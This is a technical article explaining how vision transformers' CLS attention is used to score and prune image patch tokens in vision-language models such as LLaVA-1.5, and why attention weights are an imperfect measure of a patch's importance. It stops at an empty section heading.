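# CLS attention as a measure of image patch importance in vision transformers

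## Vision transformers, the CLS token and the reason for dropping patches

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into small squares, called patches, and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It represents each patch with a vector called a patch token. Many vision transformers also have a CLS token (short for "class"), an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information from the whole image. The weights that the CLS token assigns to the patch tokens in each layer are called CLS attention, and engineers widely treat them as a score for how much each patch matters.

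Vision-language models are language models that also receive patch tokens from an image encoder. Most of their computation goes to those tokens, so dropping the ones with low scores (token pruning) reduces the computation needed to run them. People also use the score as an explanation, since a map of the weights laid over the image seems to show which parts mattered to the network. The two uses need different evidence, because a pruned model can keep its accuracy even if the map is a poor guide to what the full model was using.

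### Patches and tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, which was designed for text, to images with as few changes as they could. The network cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 336 × 336 image with 14 × 14 patches gives a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The network flattens these into a vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the patch token, which has 1,024 numbers in the "Large" size of the model. It then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. Without this vector, the network would have no information about how the patches are arranged.

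The CLS token starts out as a learned vector that is the same for every image. It sits at the front of the sequence and passes through all the layers with the patch tokens, picking up information from them. Its final state summarizes the image, and the last step of a classifier uses only that state. Dosovitskiy and colleagues borrowed this arrangement from text models, but it isn't essential. When they averaged the patch tokens instead, the classifier worked about equally well once they had changed the learning rate. Some encoders, such as SigLIP, have no CLS token, so pruning methods use received attention instead, which is the average attention a patch gets from all other tokens.

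### Self-attention and the CLS row

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. From each token's vector a layer computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. To update a given token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence (its own included), which gives one raw score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The results are all positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights, and the update is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V:

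A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Each row of A holds the weights for updating one token. The CLS token comes first in the sequence, so its weights are the first row:

a = softmax(q_CLS Kᵀ / √d)

Take an image of only three patches, and suppose the raw scores in the CLS row are 0 for the CLS token itself and 2, 1 and −1 for the patches. Softmax turns these into 0.09, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03. With made-up numbers for the other rows, the whole matrix might look like this:

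| Token to update | Weight on CLS | Weight on patch 1 | Weight on patch 2 | Weight on patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.09 | **0.64** | **0.24** | **0.03** |
| Patch 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Patch 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Patch 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The three bold numbers are the CLS attention. They add up to slightly less than 1 because the CLS token also attends to itself. For 576 patches, the matrix is 577 by 577, and a pruning method that relies on CLS attention uses 576 numbers from a single row.

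Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The Large model has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and each head's queries are 64 numbers long. One pass over an image therefore produces 384 CLS rows, so "the CLS attention" of an image always implies a choice of layer and, usually, an average over heads.

Each layer adds the attention output to each token's existing vector instead of replacing it, and then runs every token separately through a small feed-forward network. After the first layer, a patch token therefore contains information from other patches as well as its own. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already spread their weight over most of the image. A large weight on patch token 200 late in the network is a weight on whatever the vector at position 200 contains by then.

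### CLIP and LLaVA-1.5

Most of the pruning work uses an image encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Training pushes an image's vector close to the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions, with closeness measured by cosine similarity. Li, Koh and Du (2024) point out in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a vision-language model) that the image vector is the final CLS token after one learned projection. So CLIP's training shaped the patch tokens only through what they pass to the CLS token, and the last layer's patch outputs had no effect on the training objective.

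LLaVA is a vision-language model that uses the discarded patch tokens. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, through a single learned matrix that maps patch tokens into the space of word vectors. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the matrix alone, then trained the matrix and the language model together. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the image size to 336 by 336 pixels.

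That version became the standard model for testing pruning methods. Its language model gets 576 patch tokens per image, while *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the text typically comes to fewer than 100 tokens. The model is now old and small, but researchers still test new methods on it first. *CLASP* (2026), for instance, reports each pruned model's score as a percentage of the unpruned 576-token model's score, a figure known as retention.

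The encoder outputs 577 vectors, but the language model receives 576 because LLaVA's default setting drops the CLS token. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation lists the defaults as 576 image tokens, features from the second-to-last encoder layer, and a selection strategy named "default". The documentation for MindNLP, another model library, says this strategy removes the CLS token and keeps the rest. The LLaVA code in vLLM, a program for running language models, subtracts one from the encoder's token count to account for the removed token.

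CLS attention in LLaVA-1.5 thus comes from a token that the language model never receives. The weights describe how CLIP put together its own summary, which it learned to do in order to match captions. The encoder also runs on the image alone, before any question comes in, so the scores for a street scene are the same whether the user wants to know the colour of the bus or the name on the shop sign. (A rival score, text-to-image attention, comes from inside the language model and does depend on the question.)

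Li and colleagues tested how much the CLS summary leaves out using What's Up, a set of paired photographs that differ only in a spatial relation, such as whether a mug is to the left or right of a plate. A model scores on a pair only if it matches both pictures to the correct captions, so guessing gets 25%. On one left/right subset, CLIP got 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, got 93.2%. The researchers then trained a LLaVA on only the CLS token, and it got 8.7%, against 68.9% for a version trained the same way on patch tokens. The patch tokens contained the layout, but neither CLIP nor the CLS-only LLaVA could recover it from the CLS token. These results make it less obvious that the patches that matter to the CLS token also matter to the language model. They don't settle the question, because the CLS token could give the most weight to the right patches and still summarize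 them poorly.

### What the patches cost

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SinkPruner*, approximate the arithmetic operations that a language model needs to process its input as

T × (4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm)

where T is the number of layers, n the number of tokens, d the length of a token's vector (the full vector here, not a query) and m the width of the feed-forward network. The middle term comes from the attention matrix. Every token needs a score against every other, so twice the tokens means four times the work. The outer terms grow in step with n.

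The quadratic term is a small part of the computation at LLaVA-1.5's size, although pruning papers tend to stress it. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna has 32 layers, d = 4,096 and m = 11,008. For 576 patch tokens and 100 text tokens, the formula gives about 3.5 trillion operations, of which the quadratic term accounts for only 3%. It equals the other two terms combined at n = 2d + m, which is 19,200 tokens. The image requires so much computation mainly because it makes up 85% of the sequence.

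Higher resolution quickly makes this worse. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor model, takes images of up to 672 by 672 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *LLaVA-NeXT* page. It encodes such an image as four separate tiles of 336 by 336, plus a shrunken copy of the whole picture for context, so the language model gets 5 × 576 = 2,880 patch tokens. For that many tokens, the formula gives about 17 trillion operations, 13% of them from the quadratic term. If a pruning method keeps 320 of the 2,880, as *CLASP* does in one test, the total drops to roughly an eighth. The quadratic term dominates for long videos, because an hour of video at one frame per second can exceed two million tokens.

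Running time falls less than the number of operations. *[CLS] Token Tells Everything Needed for Training-free Efficient MLLMs* (2024) reports timings for LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, a benchmark of short-answer questions about images. The full run took 3,018 seconds, the run with 128 patch tokens took 2,049 and the run with 64 took 1,750. By the formula, with 100 text tokens, the 128-token run should need a third of the operations, yet it took two thirds of the time. Part of the gap is presumably fixed overhead, since the image encoder still has to process all 576 patches before they can be scored. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap, with a 91% cut in operations reducing delay by 75%.

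### Sufficiency and reliance

If LLaVA-1.5 answers a question correctly after pruning keeps only 64 of its 576 patch tokens, those 64 tokens were sufficient for that answer. The pruning run doesn't test whether the full model relies on the same 64 tokens when it has all 576.

If a photograph shows a bus's route number, 42, on both its front and its side, a model that keeps only the front patches or only the side patches will still answer "42" when asked for the number. The full model might get the number from either place or from both. Such redundancy is probably common, because neighbouring patches resemble each other and the encoder has mixed information across positions before pruning. Pruning also changes the computation. Softmax makes each row of attention weights add up to 1, so removing tokens increases the weights on the remaining ones, and the language model may reach the same answer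 in a different way.

Testing whether a model relies on certain patches requires disturbing them in the full input and checking whether the output changes. *Not All Patches Are What You Need* (Liang, Ge and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both this test and a test of sufficiency on an image classifier. When background patches were masked, the prediction stayed correct, so the remaining patches were sufficient. When patches on the object were masked, the prediction went wrong, so the classifier relied on them. These are a few illustrative pictures, and the masks were chosen by image content rather than CLS score. They support the common-sense view that objects matter more than backgrounds, but they don't test whether CLS attention finds the objects.

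A set of patches can be enough for good performance without being the set that the full model relies on. In *[CLS] Token Tells Everything Needed for Training-free Efficient MLLMs*, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 59.5 over four benchmarks with the 128 patches that had the highest CLS attention, and 57.5 with 128 patches picked at random. A random 128 of the 576 patches will share only about 28 with the CLS selection, so the two sets differed in about 100 patches but scored only two points apart. They can't both be the set that the full model relies on, and perhaps neither is. The model may use a little information from patches across the whole image.

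Average accuracy is an imprecise measure even of sufficiency. The unpruned model gets only 62% on GQA, so a pruned model could score close to that while getting a somewhat different set of questions right. This may not matter to an engineer who wants a model that needs less compute. But using the CLS map to explain the model's answer requires evidence of reliance from experiments that perturb the full model.

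## How CLS attention becomes a keep-or-drop score

### The DINO maps and the EViT argument

The belief that CLS attention finds the important patches owes much to DINO, a way of training vision transformers without labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) took two large crops and several small ones from each image and used two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. The student processes every crop and the teacher only the large ones, and training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. All these outputs come from the CLS token, and the training data never includes the names or locations of objects.

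Even so, the CLS attention in the last layer traced the outlines of objects. Different heads picked out different objects or parts, some as small as a flag. To test how well the attention matched objects, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of each attention map's total weight and compared them with the true object outlines in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of annotated photographs. They scored the match by Jaccard similarity, the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers. With the best head of a small network, DINO scored 45.9 out of 100, compared with 27.3 for a network of the same size trained on labelled images and 22.0 for the random baseline.

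The outlines therefore depend heavily on the training method. *Teaching Matters* (2022) reports a similar test on every layer of several encoders. CLIP's late layers did much worse than those of the self-supervised models, although its early and middle layers came closer. This matters for pruning because most methods for LLaVA take the score from CLIP's late layers. Even for DINO, *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes the maps as too noisy to locate objects directly, since training optimizes the CLS token for matching whole images.

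Liang and colleagues gave a more mechanical argument for EViT, their method for pruning image classifiers. Each head updates the CLS token with a weighted sum of value vectors, so the weight aᵢ sets how much of token i goes into the sum. They assumed that aᵢ therefore also measures the token's importance, but it is not always a reliable measure, because a large weight on a very short value vector adds little. They also cited the DINO maps as support, but they tested EViT on DeiT, a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Caron and colleagues found that this kind of training produced outlines barely better than random.

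### From weights to a ranking

The basic recipe has five steps.

1. Choose a layer of the encoder.
2. In each head of that layer, take the CLS row of the attention matrix and leave out the CLS token's weight on itself.
3. Average the rows over the heads, which gives one score per patch.
4. Rank the patches and keep the top k, where k is the token budget.
5. Pass the kept tokens on in their original order.

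With H heads, and aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ for the weight that head h puts on patch i, the score is

sᵢ = (aᵢ⁽¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽²⁾ + … + aᵢ⁽ᴴ⁾) / H

*A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the top-k rule as the general form of pruning by encoder attention. The rule is appealing largely because it needs no training and almost no extra computation, since the encoder already computes the attention weights.

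For LLaVA, the score usually comes from CLS attention in the second-to-last layer, because the language model gets its patch tokens from there. There is still a small mismatch, because that layer's attention weights apply to the vectors that enter it, while the language model receives the vectors that leave it, after one more round of mixing.

Step 3 can change which patches are kept. Suppose an encoder has two heads and an image has four patches, two of which will be kept. This example ignores the CLS token's weight on itself.

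| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | |
| Mean of the heads | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3 and 2 |
| Maximum of the heads | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 2 and 4 |

Patch 3 ranks second in both heads, so it has the highest mean. The maximum rule drops it and keeps the patch each head attends to most. If patch 2 shows a dog, patch 4 a ball and patch 3 the grass between them, the mean rule keeps the dog and the grass and drops the ball. This could happen with real images too, since DINO's heads attended to different objects.

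The effect can be larger with more heads. In CLIP's Large model, a patch that gets 2% of one head's attention and none from the other 15 has a mean of 0.125%. That is below the 0.17% that each of 576 patches would get if attention were even, although the one head gave it more than eleven times that share. Nearly all the methods below use the mean anyway. Some add the heads up instead, which gives the same ranking.

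### Pruning inside the encoder

The first methods were for image classifiers, where the encoder is the whole model and the only way to save computation is to drop patches partway through. *Which Tokens to Use?* (Haurum, Escalera and colleagues, 2023) describes the common arrangement. The network prunes at three points, which in a 12-layer DeiT are the 4th, 7th and 10th layers, and keeps the same share of the remaining patches each time. A DeiT starts with 196 patches, so a keep rate of 0.7 leaves 137, then 96, then 67, about a third of the original. A keep rate of 0.25 leaves 49, then 12, then 3. The paper calls the plain version Top-K. It applies the recipe above at each stage and discards the patches it doesn't select.

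Pruning in stages makes later scores depend on earlier ones. After the 4th layer drops a patch, the CLS token can't attend to it in the 7th, so the patch stays dropped even if it would have scored well there.

EViT is Top-K with two additions. The first is a fused token, which carries some of the information in the dropped patches:

x_fused = Σ aᵢxᵢ, summed over the dropped patches

Here aᵢ is the head-averaged score and xᵢ the token's vector. In the four-patch example, the mean rule drops patches 1 and 4, so the fused token is 0.10x₁ + 0.25x₄. If x₁ = (2, 0) and x₄ = (0, 4), the fused token is (0.2, 1.0). It goes on to the next layer with the kept patches, 3 and 2.

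Liang and colleagues call this a weighted average, but the weights in their formula add up to 0.35 here instead of 1. Dividing by 0.35 would give a true average, (0.57, 2.86), which points in the same direction but is almost three times as long. The difference is probably minor because vision transformers of this type rescale every vector before computing attention, so later layers mostly depend on its direction. However, those layers can change a short vector more easily.

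The second addition is training with pruning in place. Liang and colleagues found that removing low-scoring patches from an already trained classifier reduced accuracy too much, so they pruned during training, gradually lowering the keep rate from 1 to its target. The fused token also helps here. Without it, the dropped patches would not affect the output, so training would provide no signal about whether dropping them was a mistake.

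A layer drops patches between its attention step and its feed-forward network, so a dropped patch contributes to the other tokens one last time during that attention step.

Fayyaz, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers*, changed both the score and the selection rule. Their method, ATS, multiplies each attention weight by the length of the patch's value vector, which goes some way towards closing the gap in the EViT argument:

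Sⱼ = aⱼ‖vⱼ‖ / Σ aᵢ‖vᵢ‖, summed over all patches i

Within each head, the method divides each patch's CLS attention by the total over all patches, then adds up the results across heads. The scores in every head sum to 1, so all heads contribute equally. In a plain average, a head that puts 90% of its weight on the CLS token itself has only 10% left for the patches and hardly affects their ranking.

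To select patches, ATS lays the scores end to end along a line of length 1, in patch order, and marks K evenly spaced points at 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on up to (2K − 1)/(2K). It keeps every patch whose segment contains a point. With the mean scores from the example and value vectors of equal length, patch 1 covers the line from 0 to 0.10, patch 2 from 0.10 to 0.40, patch 3 from 0.40 to 0.75 and patch 4 the rest. For K = 4, the points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The first two land on patch 2, the third on patch 3 and the fourth on patch 4. ATS counts a patch only once, so it keeps three patches and drops patch 1, whereas a top-4 rule would keep all four.

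K is thus the maximum number of patches ATS keeps, and the actual number varies from image to image. If one patch has nearly all the attention, ATS keeps only that patch. Fayyaz and colleagues found that ATS usually keeps more patches in early layers, where attention is more even, and fewer in late ones.

ATS uses sampling because softmax divides attention among similar patches. Suppose ten similar patches side by side have scores of 0.02 each, and ten other patches share the remaining 0.80 equally. A top-10 rule drops all ten similar patches, though together they hold a fifth of the attention. ATS with K = 10 samples the cumulative attention at points 0.1 apart, so two points fall within the similar patches' share and ATS keeps two of them.

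### Pruning at the encoder's output

In a vision-language model, most of the computation happens after the encoder. Shang, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLaVA-PruMerge* that CLIP's encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters, while the language model has 7 billion or more. Their method therefore runs the whole encoder and then prunes once. They also argue against reusing a classifier's pruning scheme unchanged, because a classifier needs only a good CLS token and can drop many patches while computing it, whereas a language model needs the patch tokens themselves.

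LLaVA-PruMerge takes the CLS attention from the second-to-last layer and lets the image determine how many patches to keep. Shang and colleagues saw that most patches had weights near zero and a few had much larger ones, so they borrowed a rule for spotting outliers in statistics. With Q1 and Q3 for the first and third quartiles of the scores, a patch survives if its score is above

Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

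If a quarter of the patches score below 0.0002 and another quarter above 0.0010, the cutoff is 0.0022. The rule works only because the scores are very uneven. It would keep nothing in the four-patch example, where no score is an outlier. In real images, it kept more patches when there was more detail, from an average of 16 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, to 40 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs.

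The method then merges each surviving token with the tokens most similar to it, measured by the dot product of their key vectors. A sum of the group, weighted by CLS attention, replaces the surviving token. As in EViT, the formula doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1.

A variant, PruMerge+, also keeps patches sampled at even intervals across the image, so that low-scoring regions are still represented. The published algorithm samples as many of these patches as there are outliers, which would double the number kept. But the reported averages are 5.5% of patches for PruMerge and 25% for PruMerge+, so the experiments presumably sampled more densely.

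With an adaptive count, the compute an image needs isn't known in advance. *HiRED* (Arif, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) ran the two PruMerge methods on LLaVA-NeXT, where PruMerge kept 10% of the tokens on average and PruMerge+ kept 55%. Most later methods fix the number of tokens to keep. The simplest is FasterVLM, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) presented in *[CLS] Attention is All You Need for Training-Free Visual Token Pruning*, an earlier version of *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*. FasterVLM averages the CLS row over the heads in the second-to-last layer and sets a threshold so that the desired share of patches lies above it, which amounts to a top-k rule. Zhang and colleagues found that the top 20% of patches got about 80% of the CLS attention, and they took this concentration as a sign that the score separates important patches from the rest. However, it shows only that a few patches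 score much higher than the others, and those may not be the important ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried merging similar tokens into the kept ones, which made the results worse, whereas Shang and colleagues had found that merging helped.

A pure top-k rule can use much of its budget on near-duplicates, such as a dozen patches from one dog's back. VisionZip and VisPruner, Zhang and colleagues' successor to FasterVLM, both reserve part of the budget to avoid this. *Beyond Attention or Similarity* (2025) describes VisionZip as first keeping the highest-scoring patches, called dominant tokens, and then clustering the rest into a small number of contextual tokens. Each contextual token blends many patches. *VISion On Request* (2026) reports a VisionZip test with a budget of 128 tokens per encoder input, split into 104 dominant and 24 contextual tokens. VisPruner also keeps the highest-scoring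 patches first, but it then removes near-duplicates among the remaining patches and fills the rest of the budget with the patches that are left, without blending them.

VisionZip has remained a standard point of comparison, and *LoopZip* (2026), from November 2026, still includes it.

### Using more than one layer

All the output-stage methods so far take their scores from a single layer. *[CLS] Token Tells Everything Needed for Training-free Efficient MLLMs* introduces VTC-CLS, which averages the scores over several consecutive layers ending at the second-to-last, then applies the top-k rule. The reasoning is that the CLS token may attend to objects of different sizes in different layers, so scores from one layer could be biased.

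Arif and colleagues designed HiRED for models that tile large images, such as LLaVA-NeXT, which encodes four tiles and a shrunken copy of the whole image. HiRED uses CLS attention from the first layer to divide tokens among the tiles, and from the final layer to choose which patches to keep in each tile and in the whole-image copy. Suppose the budget is 576 tokens, a fifth of LLaVA-NeXT's 2,880. HiRED gives a fixed share to the whole-image copy, say half, or 288 tokens. To divide the other 288 among the tiles, it adds up the whole-image copy's first-layer CLS attention weights within each tile's area. If those sums are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, the tiles get 115, 86, 57 and 28 tokens, and two go unused because HiRED rounds down.

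Arif and colleagues chose the layers by looking at attention maps. In the first two layers, the weights covered the bird in their example photograph and avoided the background. In the last two, the weights were scattered over both. Arif and colleagues explain the scatter with an earlier finding that late layers store information about the whole image in a few background patches, and they treat those patches as informative and worth keeping.

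In *HiPrune*, Liu, Zhu and Du (2026) measured the overlap with objects and found a different peak. They compared the 10% of patches with the highest attention in each layer with the true object outlines in COCO, a set of everyday photographs. For CLIP's Large model, the overlap in the first layer was 0.58 times that in the middle layer, and the overlap in the last layer was 0.80 times that in the middle layer. This suggests that HiRED would do better to divide its budget using a middle layer, though the test isn't quite the same because they used received attention, not the CLS row. The published figures are only ratios, so they don't show how well even the middle layer finds objects.

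HiPrune uses this pattern to choose which patches to keep. It takes the patches with the highest scores in a middle layer as anchors and adds the patches next to them as a buffer, to keep objects in one piece and reduce the effect of errors in the scores. It fills the rest of its budget with the highest-scoring patches in the output layer. Liu, Zhu and Du call these register tokens and expect them to hold information about the whole image. We can't tell from their high scores whether these patches are worth keeping, because that depends on what they contain.

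### Encoders without a CLS token

SigLIP has no CLS row to read, so pruning methods use received attention, a substitute that *VISion On Request* credits to VisionZip's authors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SeGPruner*, write it out for the encoder's last layer. With N patches and Aᵢⱼ for the weight that patch i puts on patch j, the score of patch j is the mean of its column:

sⱼ = (A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + Aₙⱼ) / N, with n = N

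Unlike CLS attention, which describes how one token gathers information, this column average describes how much a patch contributes to all the others. In the earlier three-patch matrix, the CLS row weights were 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03, while the column averages over the three patch rows are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27. The order is the same, but the gaps are much smaller, so a rule based on outliers or a threshold would behave quite differently.

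Part of the reason is that the formula includes each patch's weight on itself, although the method is usually described as using attention from all *other* tokens. Patch 3 has a weight of 0.60 on itself and gets only 0.10 from each of its neighbours. Without the self-weights, the three scores are 0.175, 0.15 and 0.10. A patch that attends mostly to itself can therefore rank high on a score meant to measure its value to the rest of the image.

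Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models from Alibaba, also has no CLS token in its encoder. In most of the encoder's layers, a patch receives attention only from patches in the same small window, so the score should come from one of the few layers in which every patch attends to every other. The encoder also merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token at the end, so a pruning method has to combine four scores into one.

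CLIP allows both scores, which gives some evidence of how well average patch attention substitutes for CLS attention. In *Teaching Matters*, object masks made from average patch attention were comparable with those from CLS attention, and for CLIP they improved greatly in the final layer. Average patch attention did worse in pruning, where Zhang and colleagues cut LLaVA-1.5 to 58 tokens. The model scored 70.4 with it and 75.9 with CLS attention on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Average patch attention may work better in SigLIP, which never had a CLS token to collect the summary, but a test on CLIP can't show that.

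## What an attention weight measures

Liang and colleagues called it "natural to assume" that a patch matters to the model if the CLS token gives it a large weight, and all these pruning methods depend on that assumption. It can fail in several ways, two of which follow from the weighted sum that updates the CLS token.

### Weights and value vectors

In a single head, the CLS token's update is

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

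Patch i therefore contributes the vector aᵢvᵢ, whose length is aᵢ‖vᵢ‖. If patch A has a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 1, while patch B has a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 5, then A's contribution has length 0.30 and B's has length 0.50. A rule that prunes by attention weight and keeps only one of the two would keep A, although B adds the longer vector to the CLS token.

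This can happen because the two factors come from different learned matrices, and nothing in the design makes a large weight go with a long value vector. The query and key matrices produce the weights, while the value matrix, together with an output matrix that maps each head's result back to full size, determines what the head adds. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this separation to interpret CLIP's heads from the value and output matrices alone, without running any images through the network.

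The best-known measurements of this mismatch come from text. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi et al. (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model with its own CLS token, and recorded both the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, although in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, got very large weights but contributed little, because its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was almost zero (−0.06).

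These results are fairly reassuring for ordinary tokens. If most lengths fall between 0.78 and 1.22 times the mean, they can reverse the order of two tokens only when the tokens' weights are within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. The fivefold gap in the example above would be unusual. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested both rankings on a German-to-English translation model, using word correspondences marked by human annotators. Choosing the source word with the largest contribution gave an error rate of 25.0% in the best layer, compared with 29.8% for the largest weight, so the correction helped modestly.

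The more serious risk is that some tokens get large weights for reasons unrelated to their content, as BERT's separators do. Images have no separators, but *Bifocal* (2026) finds that CLS attention rises with the length of the patch token and that the longest tokens lie mostly on the background.

### Value vectors that cancel

Length isn't enough either, because vectors can point in opposite directions. In this example, half of the CLS token's attention weight goes to tokens whose value vectors have zero length, and the rest goes to three patches.

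| | Weight | Value vector | Contribution | Length of contribution | Share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.30 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 100% |
| Patch 2 | 0.10 | (5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0% |
| Patch 3 | 0.10 | (−5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0% |

The contributions sum to an update of (0, 0.3). Patches 2 and 3 have the longest contributions, but they cancel, so the whole update comes from patch 1.

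The last column is a measure that Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define as

cᵢ = aᵢ × (‖vᵢ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(vᵢ, o)

A patch's share of the final update to the CLS token is its attention weight, times the length of its value vector relative to the length of the update, times the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The shares add up to 1, and a patch whose value vector points against the update has a negative share.

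A patch with a share of 0% may still be unsafe to drop. Without patch 2, nothing cancels patch 3, and the update becomes (−0.5, 0.3) before softmax rescales the remaining weights. Pruning depends on how much the result changes when a patch is removed, which is a different quantity from what the patch adds to the result. *DCP-Prune* (2026) moves toward measuring this change by adding a term to the CLS score, computed by removing a token, rescaling the other weights and recomputing the attention outputs.

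Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the three factors in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Excluding the first token in each text, which behaves unusually, the attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contributions. Multiplying the weight by length raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by direction instead raised it to 83%. Since the contribution is defined as the product of all three factors, these figures only show which factors vary most. A removal test on four language models gives better evidence. They zeroed the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest, and the models' predictions suffered most when the tokens were ranked by contribution and least when they were ranked by raw attention. They tested only text models, though the formula applies to any attention layer, including those in vision transformers.

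They also found that a short vector can still affect a model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues had taken the separator's large weight and short vector to mean that the head was doing nothing. In Llama, the first token of a text has the same combination, but its value vector points slightly against the others. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank that vector towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse.

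### What has already mixed in

So far, vᵢ has stood for patch i, but by the late layers it holds information from many patches. For example, by layer 23 the vector for a patch of grass beside a dog may hold much of the information about the dog. If the CLS token then gives that vector a large weight, the attention map highlights the grass, even though the information came from the dog.

This is a failure if the map is meant to explain the model. It may not matter for pruning at the encoder's output, because the language model receives the late-layer token rather than the original image patch. A method that keeps the token at the grass position keeps the information about the dog, so the map is still a good guide to which tokens to keep, even though it looks odd.

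A single attention map also leaves out the skip connection (which adds each layer's update to the existing vector), the normalization that rescales vectors, and the feed-forward network. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) measured how much of a token's vector after an attention step comes from other tokens. The weights alone suggested 97% for BERT, but the figure fell to 19% when value vectors, skip connections and normalization were included, because the token's existing vector was much longer than what attention added to it.

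That average probably understates the effect on a CLS token. Kobayashi and colleagues found more mixing in the tokens that stand in for a hidden word, which have to gather their content from the rest of the sentence. CLIP's CLS token starts out the same for every image, so all its information about the image must come from the patches.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace late attention back to the original inputs. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads, mixes it half and half with the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results across all L layers:

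Ãₗ = 0.5Aₗ + 0.5I

R = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁

The CLS row of R is the new importance map. Each entry is a sum over all routes from a patch to the CLS token, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

Suppose an encoder has two layers, a CLS token and two patches. In layer 2, the CLS token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.2 and patch 2 a weight of 0.8, so the raw map strongly favours patch 2. But in layer 1, patch 2 gave a weight of 0.8 to patch 1 and 0.2 to itself, while the other tokens attended only to themselves. Rollout therefore ranks patch 1 first, with a score of 0.26, of which 0.10 comes directly and 0.16 through patch 2. Patch 2 gets 0.24, and the CLS token keeps 0.50.

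That result depends on the assumption that attention and the skip connection have equal weight. If each layer weighted attention at 0.2 and the skip connection at 0.8, which is closer to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, patch 1 would score 0.07 and patch 2 would score 0.13, the same order as in the raw map.

Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, so their length and direction don't affect the result, and it ignores the feed-forward networks and normalization. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged that they were "making many simplifying assumptions". On a small text model, rollout still agreed with the effect of blanking out individual words much better than raw attention did. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix contains, not for how the model's vectors evolve.

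Rollout can also stop distinguishing tokens in deep models. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, analyses it with a coefficient that is 0 when all rows of a matrix are identical and 1 when at least two rows have no overlap. Multiplying in another layer can never raise this coefficient, and the coefficient of a product is usually much smaller than the product of the separate coefficients. As the coefficient nears 0, the CLS row becomes almost the same as the row of any patch. The patch tokens themselves may still be distinguishable, because the matrices cover only part of what each layer does. Rola also notes that DINOv2, a successor to DINO, learns how strongly each layer's update counts, so the true balance between a layer's input and its update isn't exactly half and half.

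### Averaged heads and a fixed map

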